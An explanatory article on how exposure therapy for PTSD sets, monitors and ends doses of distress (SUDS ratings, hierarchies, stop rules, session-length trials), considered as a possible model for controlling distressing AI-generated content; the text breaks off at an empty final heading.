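# Dosing and stopping rules from trauma therapy as controls on distressing AI-generated content

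## Exposure therapy, distress and generated content

Exposure therapy is a psychological treatment in which a person repeatedly faces feared but safe situations, objects or memories. Therapists use it for phobias, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The treatment causes distress on purpose, so therapists have developed ways to choose how much to start with, track it, and decide when an exposure has lasted long enough. Generative AI systems can now produce upsetting text, speech, images and scenes on demand, often for people who are alone and sometimes for people who did not expect to be upset. Whether therapists' controls would work on this material depends on what those controls do in therapy and why.

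### PTSD, complex PTSD and avoidance

Some people develop PTSD after events such as war, sexual violence, accidents or disasters. They re-experience the event in unwanted memories, nightmares or flashbacks, and during a flashback they may briefly act as though it were happening again. They avoid reminders of the event, and they stay tense and watchful even when they are not in danger. Most people who go through such events recover without treatment. According to the Pan American Health Organization's fact sheet *Post-traumatic stress disorder*, around 70% of people worldwide live through a potentially traumatic event, and 5.6% of those people develop PTSD.

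Complex PTSD has all the symptoms of PTSD, plus lasting difficulties with regulating emotion, self-image and relationships. It usually follows repeated trauma that the person could not escape, such as childhood abuse or torture, but the diagnosis depends on the symptoms, not the kind of event. It is a diagnosis in the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, but not in the American manual, DSM-5 (*Psychotherapy for complex post-traumatic stress disorder*, 2026). The memories tend to be highly individual. Degenhard and Rietzler (2025), in *Describe Me Something You Do Not Remember*, point out that combat veterans often share enough experiences for one virtual scene to serve many of them, while no stock scene does the same for people with complex PTSD. Generated imagery is appealing in large part because it can be tailored to individual memories.

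Avoiding reminders of a trauma brings relief but keeps the fear going. Rauch and Foa (2006), in *Emotional Processing Theory (EPT) and Exposure Therapy for PTSD*, give the example of a driver hit by a blue car who comes to fear blue cars as well as fast driving. Blue cars are no more dangerous than red ones, and the driver would soon learn this in ordinary life. Most survivors come across such evidence when they return to their daily activities, but systematically avoiding reminders prevents this, so the fear persists. Exposure therapy provides the missing evidence by having patients face real situations (in vivo exposure) or picture the memory and recount it in detail (imaginal exposure).

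### Two accounts of how exposure works

Edna Foa and Michael Kozak proposed emotional processing theory in 1986. They described fear as a structure in memory that links a stimulus (a gun), a response (a racing heart, running away) and a meaning ("I am going to die"). Anything that matches one of these elements can set off the rest. In PTSD, the structure includes too many harmless stimuli and two false beliefs, that the world is completely dangerous and that the survivor cannot cope. To change the structure, a therapist has to activate it and then introduce information that contradicts it, so some distress in the session is necessary. As the structure changes, the fear should weaken both within a session and from one session to the next, which psychologists call habituation.

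Evidence that exposure therapy works through habituation was mixed from early on. Rauch and Foa reported that a fall in distress between sessions was consistently associated with better outcomes, but results for a fall within a session were inconsistent. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* (2026), the report of a specialist meeting, concludes that neither fear activation nor habituation reliably predicts who improves, and that fear often returns after treatment has extinguished it.

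Inhibitory learning, the main rival account, explains the return of fear more easily. On this view, the old association between reminder and danger never goes away. The patient forms another association, between the reminder and safety, and the two compete whenever the reminder appears. The patient learns the new association through surprise, when they expect something bad and it doesn't happen. Researchers call this expectancy violation, and *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues, 2025) describes how a therapist can build a session around it. The patient names a feared outcome specific enough to test, such as "I will suffocate", and rates how likely it is. After recounting the memory, the patient says whether the feared outcome occurred and what they learned. It did not occur in 81 of 88 such exercises.

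Kooistra and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. They randomly assigned 60 patients with PTSD to a single 90-minute session focused on either testing predictions or prolonged recounting in the habituation tradition. A week later, the groups did not differ in fear responses or symptoms, although concern about threatening outcomes had fallen further in the prediction-testing group. The study had enough participants to detect only a large difference, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either method.

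The two theories imply different points at which to end a session. Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, link emotional processing theory to habituation and inhibitory learning to the formation of new associations. If exposure works through habituation, a session should last until distress has fallen, but if it works through surprise, the session can end once the patient has tested the prediction, even if distress is still high. In an experiment on panic symptoms discussed by Kooistra and colleagues, one group continued exposure until they put the chance of the feared outcome below 5%. They did better than participants whose session followed the usual fear-reduction approach, but they also went through more rounds of exposure, which may account for the result.

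### The vocabulary of dose

Dose is the intensity, duration and frequency of contact with distressing material. An hour recounting an assault with eyes closed is a larger dose than five minutes describing the street where it happened. Therapists track the effect of a dose with the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), on which patients rate their distress from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). Patients usually decide in advance what 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 mean for them, so the ratings are of little use for comparing one person's distress with another's.

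Therapist and patient draw up a hierarchy, a list of feared items ordered by expected distress, to decide where to begin. For a patient with social anxiety, *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) puts meeting two or three friends near the bottom and giving a public talk near the top.

The dose of exposure can be too low or too high. In under-engagement, the person connects too little with the material emotionally for the exposure to work. Rauch and Foa describe Ms. M, who told the story of her car crash in a flat voice and left out coming round and being unable to feel her legs. Her SUDS ratings never went above 50. In over-engagement, the person is so distressed that they lose contact with the present and cannot learn from the exposure. Ms. P, recounting a rape from 15 years earlier, kept brushing long hair from her face, although her hair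 was now short, and then jumped from her chair and screamed. She came away feeling that she had failed, and with more reason to believe that she could not control herself if she thought about the rape.

Titration means raising or lowering the dose based on how the person reacts. Ms. M's therapist raised it by asking about the frightening moments and what she thought and felt during them. Ms. P's therapist lowered it by having her tell the story with her eyes open and reminding her that it was a memory. Clinicians are taught to avoid over-engagement, but Rauch and Foa acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had shown empirically that it makes treatment less effective.

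A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which an exposure ends. For in vivo exposure, Rauch and Foa's usual guide is to stay until SUDS has dropped to half its peak or 30 minutes have passed. A patient whose distress reaches 80 in a shopping mall would stay until it fell to 40, or for half an hour. This rule mainly keeps patients from leaving too soon, though people outside the field may expect a stop rule to protect them from too much distress. A patient who walks out at 80 has avoided the mall again and has had little chance to learn that nothing terrible happens there.

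Dissociation, a disruption of awareness, memory or perception, complicates all of these measures. *Building an Operational Definition of Grounding* (2025) reports that people describe floating outside their bodies or watching events as if they were a film. In brain-imaging work summarised in *Emotion Modulation in PTSD*, about 70% of patients who listened to an account of their own trauma relived it, and their heart rates rose. The other 30% tended to dissociate. A low SUDS rating can therefore come from a patient who has grown calmer, one who is keeping an emotional distance from the memory, as Ms. M did, or one who has stopped registering much. A therapist can use the patient's face, voice and posture to help tell these apart.

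### The window of tolerance

Many clinicians describe the workable range of arousal as a "window of tolerance", within which a person can supposedly feel distress and still think and learn. A man who describes a crash with his heart pounding, but still hears and answers a question, is inside the window. He is above it if he braces for the impact as if the crash were happening again, and below it if he goes blank and cannot say where he is.

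The window of tolerance comes from developmental psychology, particularly the work of Daniel Siegel. Nordanger and Braarud (2014), in *Regulering som nøkkelbegrep og toleransevinduet som modell i en ny traumepsykologi*, explain that it first described how a caregiver calms an infant whose arousal is too high and gently rouses one whose arousal is too low. With enough of this help, the child learns to regulate arousal alone, and the window widens. Corrigan, Fisher and Nutt, in *Autonomic dysregulation and the window of tolerance model*, applied the model to the long-term effects of severe trauma, and treated self-harm and substance abuse as attempts to regulate a nervous system that reminders of the trauma easily push to extremes. The window's limits vary between people and over time, and Nordanger and Braarud add that most people can bear more in the company of someone they feel safe with.

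The window is clearly useful as a picture for patient and therapist to share, but the evidence behind it is thin. Nordanger and Braarud, who favour the model, conceded that its clinical implications had hardly been tried out. Ten years later, *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) found that body-focused therapies, some of which aim to keep patients inside the window, had spread "ahead of an established evidence base".

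The lower edge of the window is the most doubtful part of the model, which usually places dissociation there, together with low arousal. Beutler, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma-related dissociation and the autonomic nervous system*, reviewed 28 studies with 1,300 participants and found no robust evidence that dissociation and low arousal occur together. They also found no agreed bodily marker of dissociation, so a heart-rate monitor cannot reliably show when someone has dropped below the window.

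The claim that people learn badly outside the window has somewhat better support, most of it indirect. In laboratory studies, people with borderline personality disorder who dissociated heavily failed to learn which signals meant danger and which meant safety. Kleindienst, Steil and colleagues (2025), in *Is dissociation predicting the efficacy of psychological therapies for PTSD?*, followed 193 women with PTSD after childhood abuse and found that those who dissociated more before treatment improved less. An earlier meta-analysis had found almost no relationship. Kleindienst and colleagues suggest that patients with severe PTSD dissociate more but also have more room to improve, so the two effects had cancelled out. This explanation seems reasonable, and their own analysis adjusts for severity at the start. But their questionnaire covered dissociation over the previous week, so the result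 concerns people who dissociate a great deal and doesn't show how well a patient learns in the minutes when they dissociate during an exposure.

### Why generated content varies

A generative system is an AI model that produces new text, sound, images or scenes in response to input. Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, define such models as ones that learn the statistical structure of their training data. Their output resembles that data but need not copy any item in it.

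A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce different text each time it receives the same request. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Two identical requests for a short scene in which a car skids on ice may produce a near miss in one version and a dead passenger in the other. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the output still depends heavily on wording. Degenhard and Rietzler warn that a small adjustment to an image prompt can produce a completely different image, which in their setting might set off an unintended flashback. Output also depends on the length of the conversation. A chatbot normally takes the conversation so far as part of the input for each new reply, so the input for "what happens next?" is different after two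 hundred messages than after two. Developers who test only short exchanges therefore don't see what the system produces in long ones.

All this makes the dose harder to set in advance. Between sessions, Ms. P listened at home to the same recording of her own account each time. When a patient's fear is not falling, Rauch and Foa recommend repeating the same exposure in a similar context before changing anything. A system that writes a new scene each time cannot offer that repetition unless someone saves one scene and replays it, which makes the content fixed again.

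### Who is present, what is fixed, and what the distress is for

Both fixed and generated content can be used with or without a clinician present. Ms. P's recording was fixed, and she listened to it without her therapist. A therapist who creates images with a patient during a session is there to supervise the use of generated content. Someone who asks a chatbot late at night to continue a story about an assault like their own is using generated content without a clinician.

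A clinician does more in exposure therapy than decide when to stop. According to Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, therapists using virtual reality exposure set the hierarchy, monitor safety and engagement, and adapt the scene to signs of avoidance, dissociation or bodily arousal. For generated images in complex PTSD, Degenhard and Rietzler want the therapist to have full control over the level of exposure. The therapist's presence also changes the dose, so therapists sometimes reduce it. In the prediction-testing sessions that Kooistra and colleagues ran, the therapist would leave the room if being alone made the feared outcome seem more likely to the patient. Even then, the patient was in a very different position from someone using a self-guided program, in which no clinician or coach takes part. Such programs attract interest because care is scarce. According to figures cited by Bergsnev and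 Sánchez Laws, only about 28% of people who need treatment for an anxiety disorder receive any, and only an estimated 10–30% of therapies in clinical practice use exposure.

Therapy also differs in purpose from most other encounters with distressing material. Before exposure begins, the therapist explains why it should help, and the patient agrees to be distressed for that reason. The therapist can return to this explanation when the distress becomes hard to bear. A story or casual chat usually involves no such agreement. Readers of horror fiction choose to be frightened, but they have not agreed to stay frightened until a rating falls, and no therapist has chosen the material to contradict a particular false belief. Neither account of exposure therefore gives a reason to prolong their fear.

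The same SUDS score can therefore call for opposite responses. A patient who reports 80 partway through a planned exposure may do best to continue, while someone who reports 80 because a chatbot's story took a turn they never asked for has good reason to stop. Software that had only the score could not distinguish the two cases.

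## Prolonged exposure: how a therapist sets, monitors and ends a session

Prolonged exposure is a PTSD treatment that Edna Foa and colleagues built around repeated imaginal exposure to one traumatic memory, with in vivo exposure between sessions. A course usually takes 8 to 15 weekly sessions, according to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS). The original protocol had 9 to 12 sessions of 90 minutes each.

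Foa and three co-authors published the current edition of the therapist guide in 2019, and trainers have turned it into checklists, slides and lectures that set out a session almost minute by minute. The trainers agree on most points, but they work from the same guide, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the rules are right.

### Deciding whether to begin

In *Prolonged Exposure*, Hopkins uses a "session 0" to decide whether this is the right time and place for the treatment. The therapist confirms that the patient has PTSD, then asks about housing, income, violence at home, and whether a past perpetrator is still in the patient's life. The therapist also considers any self-injury, suicidal behaviour, violence or disordered eating, because exposure might temporarily make them worse, and asks whether the patient can spare several hours a week.

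Hopkins would treat active psychosis or mania before PTSD, since either would interfere with learning, but considers exposure safe once the patient is stable. For patients at imminent risk of killing themselves or someone else, Hopkins suggests starting with dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing intense emotion and self-destructive urges. Depression is usually not a reason to delay exposure, because it often improves along with the PTSD.

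Clinicians disagree about whether exposure suits patients who dissociate. Hopkins prefers it to cognitive treatments for these patients, and cites research in which some of them did better with it. Stevens, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure therapy for PTSD during pregnancy*, excluded anyone with severe dissociative symptoms from a small pilot study. Researchers agree more about excluding patients with psychosis or a risk of suicide. Difede, Rothbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing exposure therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, compared imaginal exposure with a virtual reality version in 192 US service members and veterans. They excluded people with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, a current risk of suicide or homicide, or recent substance dependence. The rules for handling distress in a session were therefore developed with patients whom a clinician had already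 judged able to take part.

The therapist keeps checking the patient's symptoms once treatment starts. *Prolonged Exposure Consultant Training Program* (Sherrill, Zwiebach and colleagues, 2020) has the therapist start every session with two questionnaires, one on PTSD symptoms and one on depression. Psychotherapy Academy, a training company, suggests using standard questionnaires every other session. Under either schedule, the therapist can track how the patient is doing from week to week as well as how they felt during the exposure.

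### The rationale and the hierarchy

In the first session, the therapist spends about 25 minutes explaining why avoidance keeps PTSD going and what exposure involves. The therapist says plainly that the work can be distressing and that the patient may phone between sessions for support. Sherrill and colleagues include a form on which a supervisor rates how well the patient seemed to understand this, from poor to excellent. Therapist and patient also choose which memory to work on, and the patient learns a slow breathing exercise. Hopkins recommends practising it at calm times, because a patient who uses it to get through an exposure may be avoiding the distress.

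The therapist introduces SUDS in the second session. Hopkins wants patients to tie points on the scale to specific past events, and gives "the mall on a Saturday" as a bad anchor for 75. This is probably because the mall should become less distressing as treatment works, so a 75 in week eight would mean less distress than a 75 in week two.

Next they write the hierarchy for in vivo exposure. Sherrill and colleagues ask for 10 to 15 situations, Hopkins for at least 15. Small changes to a situation can change its score a lot. In Hopkins's sample hierarchy for a veteran, parking 100 yards from rubbish at the roadside scores 60, and parking right beside it scores 90. The back row of a cinema scores 65 and the middle scores 85. Other items would not appear on a general list of upsetting content, and make sense only to someone who knows the patient's history. On a sample list for a survivor of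 sexual assault, seeing a Pepsi logo scores 50 and drinking Pepsi scores 70.

Patients usually start with items around the middle of the scale, at 40 to 60 in Sherrill and colleagues' checklist. If the patient balks, the therapist breaks the task into smaller parts until the patient will try one. Sherrill and colleagues teach that "the best exposure is the one the patient is willing to do." The task must also actually be safe. A therapist who realises they have assigned something dangerous may need to ring the patient before the next session and suggest a different exercise.

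Ratings from these exercises can mislead a therapist who doesn't ask what the patient was doing at the time. Rothbaum, in *Safety Behaviors and In Vivo Exposure*, describes a veteran who did his shopping exposures as instructed but grew no less anxious. He turned out to be covering his wife down every aisle, scanning both ways before they turned into the next one. Trainers call this a safety behaviour, meaning something a person does to prevent the feared outcome or reduce anxiety. The person can then credit that behaviour for having come through unharmed. Carrying a tranquilliser in a pocket can have the same effect, even if the patient never takes it.

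### The first recounting

Imaginal exposure begins in the third session, after the therapist reviews the homework and explains again why exposure should help. Rothbaum has the patient start the story at least a minute or two before the event became frightening and continue until the danger has passed. The patient closes their eyes and describes the event aloud, in the present tense, with as much detail as they can manage, including thoughts and feelings. When they reach the end, they immediately start again from the beginning.

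Rothbaum tells patients to keep one foot in the memory and one in the office. They have to feel some of what they felt during the event, while knowing that it is over and that they are sitting in a chair.

Every five minutes, the therapist asks for a SUDS rating, which the patient gives quickly without leaving the remembered scene. According to Psychotherapy Academy's *Imaginal Exposure for PTSD*, the rating describes the patient's distress at that moment in the session, not how frightened they were during the event. Sherrill and colleagues count the therapist as following the protocol only if each request comes within 30 seconds of the five-minute mark. Between ratings, the therapist says little if the patient is doing well.

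Before the recounting, the therapist warns the patient that they may want to stop, and promises to help them stay with the memory if they do. In the first one or two exposures, according to Kognito's *Imaginal Exposure*, the goal is for the patient to get used to telling the story and to keep telling it "even when she wants to stop." The therapist asks few questions at first, then probes for detail once the ratings begin to fall or the patient starts to volunteer more. The dose therefore rises over several sessions, though the memory and the length of the exposure stay much the same.

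Trainers differ over how long the recounting should last:

- Rothbaum and Kognito recommend 45 to 60 minutes.
- Sherrill and colleagues specify 45 minutes for the first two exposures and 30 to 45 after that.
- Hopkins recommends 30 to 45 minutes, the same range that Difede and colleagues used in their trial.

All of them set the time in advance. A patient who finishes the story in eight minutes repeats it until the time is up.

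The therapist must not add to the story. Sherrill and colleagues remind trainees that therapists do not know what happened and that patients can be very suggestible, so nearly all prompts should be open questions such as "what else?" If the patient cannot remember something, the therapist leaves the gap and discusses it afterwards. This rule is hard to keep with a generated scene because the scene almost inevitably contains details the patient never mentioned.

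### Hot spots

From about the fifth session, the patient stops telling the whole story and concentrates on its worst moments, which therapists call hot spots. A hot spot might be the two minutes in which a driver saw the other car coming and felt the impact. The patient starts with the worst hot spot, goes over it repeatedly in more detail each time, and moves on to the next once it has become much less distressing.

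This is a large increase in dose. Before making it, Hopkins looks for signs that distress over the full memory has fallen, that the patient is avoiding a particular part, or that telling the whole story no longer produces anything new. The therapist chooses the hot spot at the start of the session and does not switch to one midway. Sherrill and colleagues suggest that therapists who are unsure switch to a hot spot after two sessions on the full memory.

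Therapists can unintentionally weaken the exposure. Sherrill and colleagues describe "hot spot drift", in which a therapist who feels uncomfortable lets the patient wander from the most painful part. To prevent this, the patient and therapist agree where the segment begins and ends and keep to those points across sessions.

In the last session, the patient goes back to telling the whole memory, usually once. This takes 15 to 25 minutes in Rothbaum's *Final Session* and 20 to 30 in Hopkins's version. The patient also re-rates the items on the original hierarchy. By this point, Rothbaum hopes the patient will say that the recordings have become boring.

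### Talking it over, and the recording

When the recounting ends, the patient opens their eyes and discusses it with the therapist, usually for 15 to 20 minutes, though Difede and colleagues allowed 30. Therapists call this "processing" and use it to help patients put into words anything they have learned.

Sherrill and colleagues print a transcript from the treatment of a soldier who had shot a child during an ambush. The therapist asks whether this is a good time to end the exposure, and the soldier says yes, his distress is now about 60. They then discuss how awkwardly the boy held his rifle and how the soldier hesitated before firing. The therapist mostly asks short questions and repeats the soldier's words. When the soldier begins to sob, the therapist keeps quiet, and a moment later the soldier says that he did his job.

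His distress continued after the exposure. Sherrill and colleagues warn that processing can stir up more emotion than the recounting did. They discourage therapists from reassuring the patient straight afterwards, because the patient's beliefs may be unusually open to change then and because rushing to comfort them can imply that strong feelings are dangerous. Rothbaum seems readier to soothe, and offers "support and calming when needed." Both want the therapist to praise the patient for doing something difficult, so they differ mainly over how soon to relieve the distress.

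Rothbaum shows patients a waiting room where they can recover after a session until they feel fit to drive. Rothbaum also lets apprehensive patients bring someone to take them home, though few need this.

The therapist records the recounting, and the patient listens to the recording once a day at home. Sherrill and colleagues say the patient should listen to all of it without a break and with eyes closed, and never while driving or just before bed. The patient writes down their ratings, and the therapist goes over them at the next session. Hopkins will not move on to imaginal exposure with a patient who has not been doing the home practice. Difede and colleagues gave no homework, but only because they were testing a drug alongside the therapy and wanted patients to be under its influence during every exposure.

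Listening to the session recording at home is the part of prolonged exposure that most resembles self-guided use, because no therapist is there. But the patient has already been through everything on the recording with a therapist, who will ask about the listening within the week.

### What the therapist watches

Rothbaum names several signs of under-engagement apart from low ratings. The patient may rush, have trouble picturing the event, or recount it in the flat tone of a police report. A mismatch between the rating and the patient's manner is also a warning, and the therapist then trusts the rating less. For example, a patient may describe an assault in detail but report a 20, or report a 90 while looking untroubled.

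Sherrill and colleagues also listen for jargon and euphemism, which can keep the event at a distance, and for commentary that takes the patient out of the scene. A patient who says "He's coming towards me" is describing the memory, while one who says "I suppose he must have had a hard life" is commenting on the attacker from the present day.

The signs of over-engagement are movement and loss of contact with the therapist, as when Rauch and Foa's patient Ms. P brushed away long hair that she no longer had. Neither crying nor a high distress rating is a sign of over-engagement. When a patient is crying and very distressed, Rothbaum says things like "Stay with it." Rothbaum changes the procedure only when the patient is too distressed to keep learning.

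The regular request for a distress rating gives the therapist a rough check on whether the patient is still aware of the present. A patient who can say how they feel in the room has at least heard the question and is aware of the room. Silence, or an answer addressed to someone in the memory, would worry a therapist more than a quick answer of 95 out of 100. The check is less reliable for dissociation, because a patient who feels cut off from events may still answer quickly.

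### Raising and lowering the dose

With an under-engaged patient, the therapist first explains again why the emotion matters and asks what the patient thinks would happen if they let themselves feel it. Some of Rothbaum's patients feared that if they began to cry they would never stop. Others felt that getting over a death would dishonour the person who had died. After discussing these fears, the therapist asks the patient to keep their eyes closed and stay in the present tense, and adds a few brief questions about the senses, such as "How does it smell?" If this doesn't help, the therapist can demonstrate a fuller recounting. The therapist should keep exchanges short, because conversation draws the patient out of the memory.

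With an over-engaged patient, the therapist does roughly the reverse. The therapist has the patient open their eyes, speak in the past tense and perhaps touch the chair they are sitting in. The therapist also talks more, reminding the patient where they are and that this is a memory. If these steps fail, Rauch and Foa have the patient write the account instead of speaking it. These changes make the memory less vivid, but the patient keeps working on it. Ms. P still reported very high distress after her therapist made such changes, but her ratings fell somewhat when she repeated the story.

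Sherrill and colleagues use much the same steps with a patient who refuses to begin. The patient may temporarily write the story, keep their eyes open, use the past tense or rely on the therapist's prompts. Sherrill and colleagues advise against switching to the second-worst event when a patient rigidly refuses to work on the worst. They also treat putting off the first recounting as a mistake and ask the trainee what the patient has learned from the delay, which is presumably that the memory really is too dangerous to revisit.

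Trainers worry far more about doses that are too low than too high. In Psychotherapy Academy's *Over-Engagement*, the lecturer reports having "rarely seen true over-engagement", in which patients lose contact with the present, and considers under-engagement the larger problem, although new therapists tend to fear the opposite. In most of the imaginal exposure errors that Sherrill and colleagues correct, the therapist also gives too little exposure, by reassuring the patient too much, letting them skip the worst details, or easing off because of a headache. This emphasis makes sense for patients who have passed a safety assessment and have a therapist beside them. But one clinician's impression of such patients is weak evidence of how often over-engagement would occur in people who are alone and have not been assessed.

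### When a session ends

Therapists usually end imaginal exposure after a set time. None of the trainers sets a SUDS score at which the therapist must stop, and none requires distress to fall before the exposure ends. The soldier in the transcript finished with a SUDS score of 60. Sherrill and colleagues tell the therapist to welcome a drop in the ratings, but also to welcome the absence of one as a sign that the patient is really connecting with the memory. Trials have examined whether a fall in distress predicts recovery.

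The rule for ending in vivo exposure combines distress with time, but the thresholds vary. Rauch and Foa use a fall to half of peak distress, or 30 minutes. Sherrill and colleagues use a 50% fall from the *initial* level, or 45 minutes to an hour. Hopkins uses 30 to 45 minutes or a 50% drop, and adds an alternative from inhibitory learning, in which the therapist designs the exercise around what the patient expects to happen and, later in treatment, perhaps even prevents distress from falling on one or two attempts.

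An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A man with PTSD sits in a crowded food court with his therapist. He believes that if his distress goes above 80, he will lose control and hit someone. They have agreed that two ratings in a row above 80, with no outburst, would be a fair test of this belief. From minute 0, he rates his distress every five minutes: 60, 80, 90, 85, 70, 55 and 45.

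| Rule | When the exposure ends | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when distress reaches 80 | Minute 5 | 80 |
| Stop when he has tested his prediction | Minute 15 | 85 |
| Stop when distress is half its peak (45) | Minute 30 | 45 |
| Stop after 30 minutes | Minute 30 | 45 |
| Stop when distress is half its starting level (30), or after 45 minutes | After minute 30, and by minute 45 | Not yet known |

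Under the first rule, he leaves while his distress is still climbing, so he never learns that it would have peaked at 90 and then fallen, or that he could sit through a 90 without hitting anyone. He may well conclude that he left just in time. Under the prediction rule, he stays ten more minutes and leaves with a higher rating, but by then he has evidence against the belief that made the food court frightening.

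The two 50% rules give different results because his distress rose after he sat down. At minute 30 it reaches 45, half of its peak, but it is still above 30, half of its starting level. The interval between ratings also matters. If the therapist had asked only every ten minutes, she would have missed the 80 and, under the "stop at 80" rule, ended the exposure at minute 10, with the man at 90.

A therapist beside him would not act on a distress rating of 90 alone. If he can still answer and describe the people around him, he stays. If he has stopped replying and seems unaware of his surroundings, the therapist gets his attention, reminds him where he is and perhaps moves with him to a quieter table in the food court, so that the exposure continues at a lower dose.

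A patient can always refuse to go on. The therapist may press them to continue but cannot make them, and relies on the agreement the two of them reached beforehand. In Difede and colleagues' trial, 60 participants dropped out, 32 of them before their first exposure and only 8 between the first and the second. Patients evidently did not leave in large numbers because of the first recounting, although many of those who might have found it hardest had already left.

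### What interrupts treatment

A therapist can suspend exposure for the same reasons that would delay starting it, above all an imminent risk of suicide or violence, even if that risk has little to do with what happened in the session. Other crises usually do not interrupt treatment. When a patient has trouble at work or at home but is in no immediate danger, Rothbaum offers support and continues treatment, reasoning that the other problems will be easier to handle once the PTSD has eased.

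Stevens and colleagues formally recorded any decision to alter or stop the procedure when they treated eight pregnant patients with probable PTSD using narrative exposure therapy. In this related treatment, the patient tells their life story in order and slows down at the worst moments. Patients had up to six sessions, with the last two by video so that therapists could first assess safety risks and build trust in person. The therapists assessed suicide risk at every session. On the chart of each patient's progress, E marked an exposure session and S marked a stop "due to safety, complication, or adverse event," a definition that does not include a distress score.

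One patient, who had attempted suicide several times, became increasingly hopeless around the fourth session. The cause seemed to be extreme anxiety about her current pregnancy, as she had lost several earlier ones. Her therapist did a full risk assessment, paused the exposures, consulted the hospital's psychiatric team and considered admitting her. She turned out not to be acutely suicidal, and her distress eased with support from the therapist and her long-term counsellor. She then resumed treatment and completed two more trauma exposures, followed by one about a happy event, the birth of a living child after several losses.

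With eight patients and no control group, the study cannot show that pausing helped her or that she would otherwise have come to harm. It does show how much the pause depended on people. The therapist knew her history, asked about suicide regardless of how the exposure had gone, had psychiatric colleagues to consult, and could bring her back into treatment once the danger had passed.

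## Trials of session length, falling distress and worsening symptoms

Researchers have tested several of the trainers' rules by changing one part of the dose and comparing how patients did. Some rules have less support than the training material suggests. Both the rules and this evidence come mostly from work with screened patients who had a therapist present.

### Shorter exposures

Emotional processing theory supports long exposures because they give distress time to fall. *The effect of imaginal exposure length on outcome of treatment for PTSD* (Van Minnen and Foa, 2006) compared 60 patients who had 60-minute imaginal exposures with 32 who had 30-minute ones. As predicted, distress fell less during the shorter exposures. But the two groups improved equally on PTSD symptoms, anxiety and depression, immediately after treatment and a month later. They also had about the same number of sessions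 and the same dropout rate.

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so later researchers used non-inferiority trials. They decide in advance how much worse a new version of a treatment could be before it would matter to patients. They accept the new version only if the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit the data, stays below that margin. Nacasch, Huppert and colleagues (2015), in *Are 60-Minute Prolonged Exposure Sessions With 20-Minute Imaginal Exposure to Traumatic Memories*, randomly assigned 39 veterans to 90-minute sessions with 40 minutes of imaginal exposure or 60-minute sessions with 20 minutes. They set the margin at 7 points on a PTSD interview. The upper end of the confidence interval was 6.00 points after treatment and 6.77 at six months, so the shorter sessions narrowly passed.

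*The Efficacy of 90-Min Versus 60-Min Sessions of Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* (Foa and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason for confidence because it was a larger trial with a stricter margin. It randomly assigned 160 active-duty military personnel to the same two session lengths. The margin was 4.69 points on the CAPS-5, a clinician's interview that scores PTSD from 0 to 80. The shorter sessions stayed within that margin after treatment and three and six months later. Patients in the shorter sessions improved about as much per session, so they did not need extra sessions to make up the time.

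According to CDMRP's *Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* (2023), a report from the military programme that funded the trial, the two kinds of session differed only in the length of the imaginal exposure. Both groups had the explanation, the discussion afterwards and the rest of the treatment. Twenty minutes of exposure is evidently enough as part of that treatment. The trial does not show that 20 minutes with a distressing memory is useful on its own, or how much shorter the exposure could be.

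### Whether distress has to fall

These trials also bear on whether patients need to calm down during an exposure. In Nacasch and colleagues' trial, patients who had shorter sessions showed a smaller fall in distress, both within and between sessions, but their outcomes were no worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the time patients had for their distress to fall was randomly assigned. Patients' negative beliefs about themselves and the world improved to a similar extent in both groups, which fits the idea that they recover by learning something rather than by waiting for the fear to subside.

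*An Empirical Review of Potential Mechanisms in Prolonged Exposure Therapy* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature. It found minimal support for the idea that the treatment works by reducing distress within sessions, and strong support for the idea that it works by changing beliefs and reducing distress between sessions.

Results for other disorders are more mixed. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study of young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in which fear that fell without deliberate effort to reduce it was associated with better outcomes. The simple difference between peak and final fear did not predict improvement. A second study of the same disorder found no link between improvement and the fall in distress over the first three exposures, while a study of anxious children aged 7 to 12 found a moderate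 link. *What happens in session does not stay in session* reports that, in group treatment for adults with various anxiety disorders, changes within exposures predicted both later improvement and dropout.

A fall in distress between sessions is a better sign of progress in PTSD, but many patients recover without one. Zoellner, in *Clinician's Corner*, describes 116 people treated with prolonged exposure. Only 35.3% had a reliable fall in distress from their first imaginal exposure to their last. The others also improved a great deal, and their final scores on measures of PTSD and depression were only about five points worse.

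Even when distress falls as patients recover, the drop in distress may not cause the recovery. Patients may find the memory less upsetting because their PTSD is already improving. Hoeboer, Oprel and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Change in subjective distress as mechanism of change in prolonged exposure therapy* that researchers had not established which change came first.

A rule that keeps patients in an exposure until their distress falls therefore has little support in PTSD, and it would have kept some patients there longer than they needed. Software that treated steady distress across sessions as a sign of failure would do little better, since it would have flagged nearly two-thirds of Zoellner's patients.

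Patients' distress ratings may also be wrong. *Comparing Heart Rate Analytical Methods to Examine Engagement* followed three veterans who wore heart-rate monitors during prolonged exposure. One gave the same distress rating through most of his sessions, so the researchers could not calculate how well his ratings matched his heart rate. For the other two, the match was usually poor at the start of treatment and closest in sessions that their therapists had independently marked as pivotal. The veteran the researchers classed as over-engaged did not benefit from treatment, while the one they classed as under-engaged did. This fits the clinical warning about over-engagement, but three patients are too few to confirm it.

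### Leaving while fear is high

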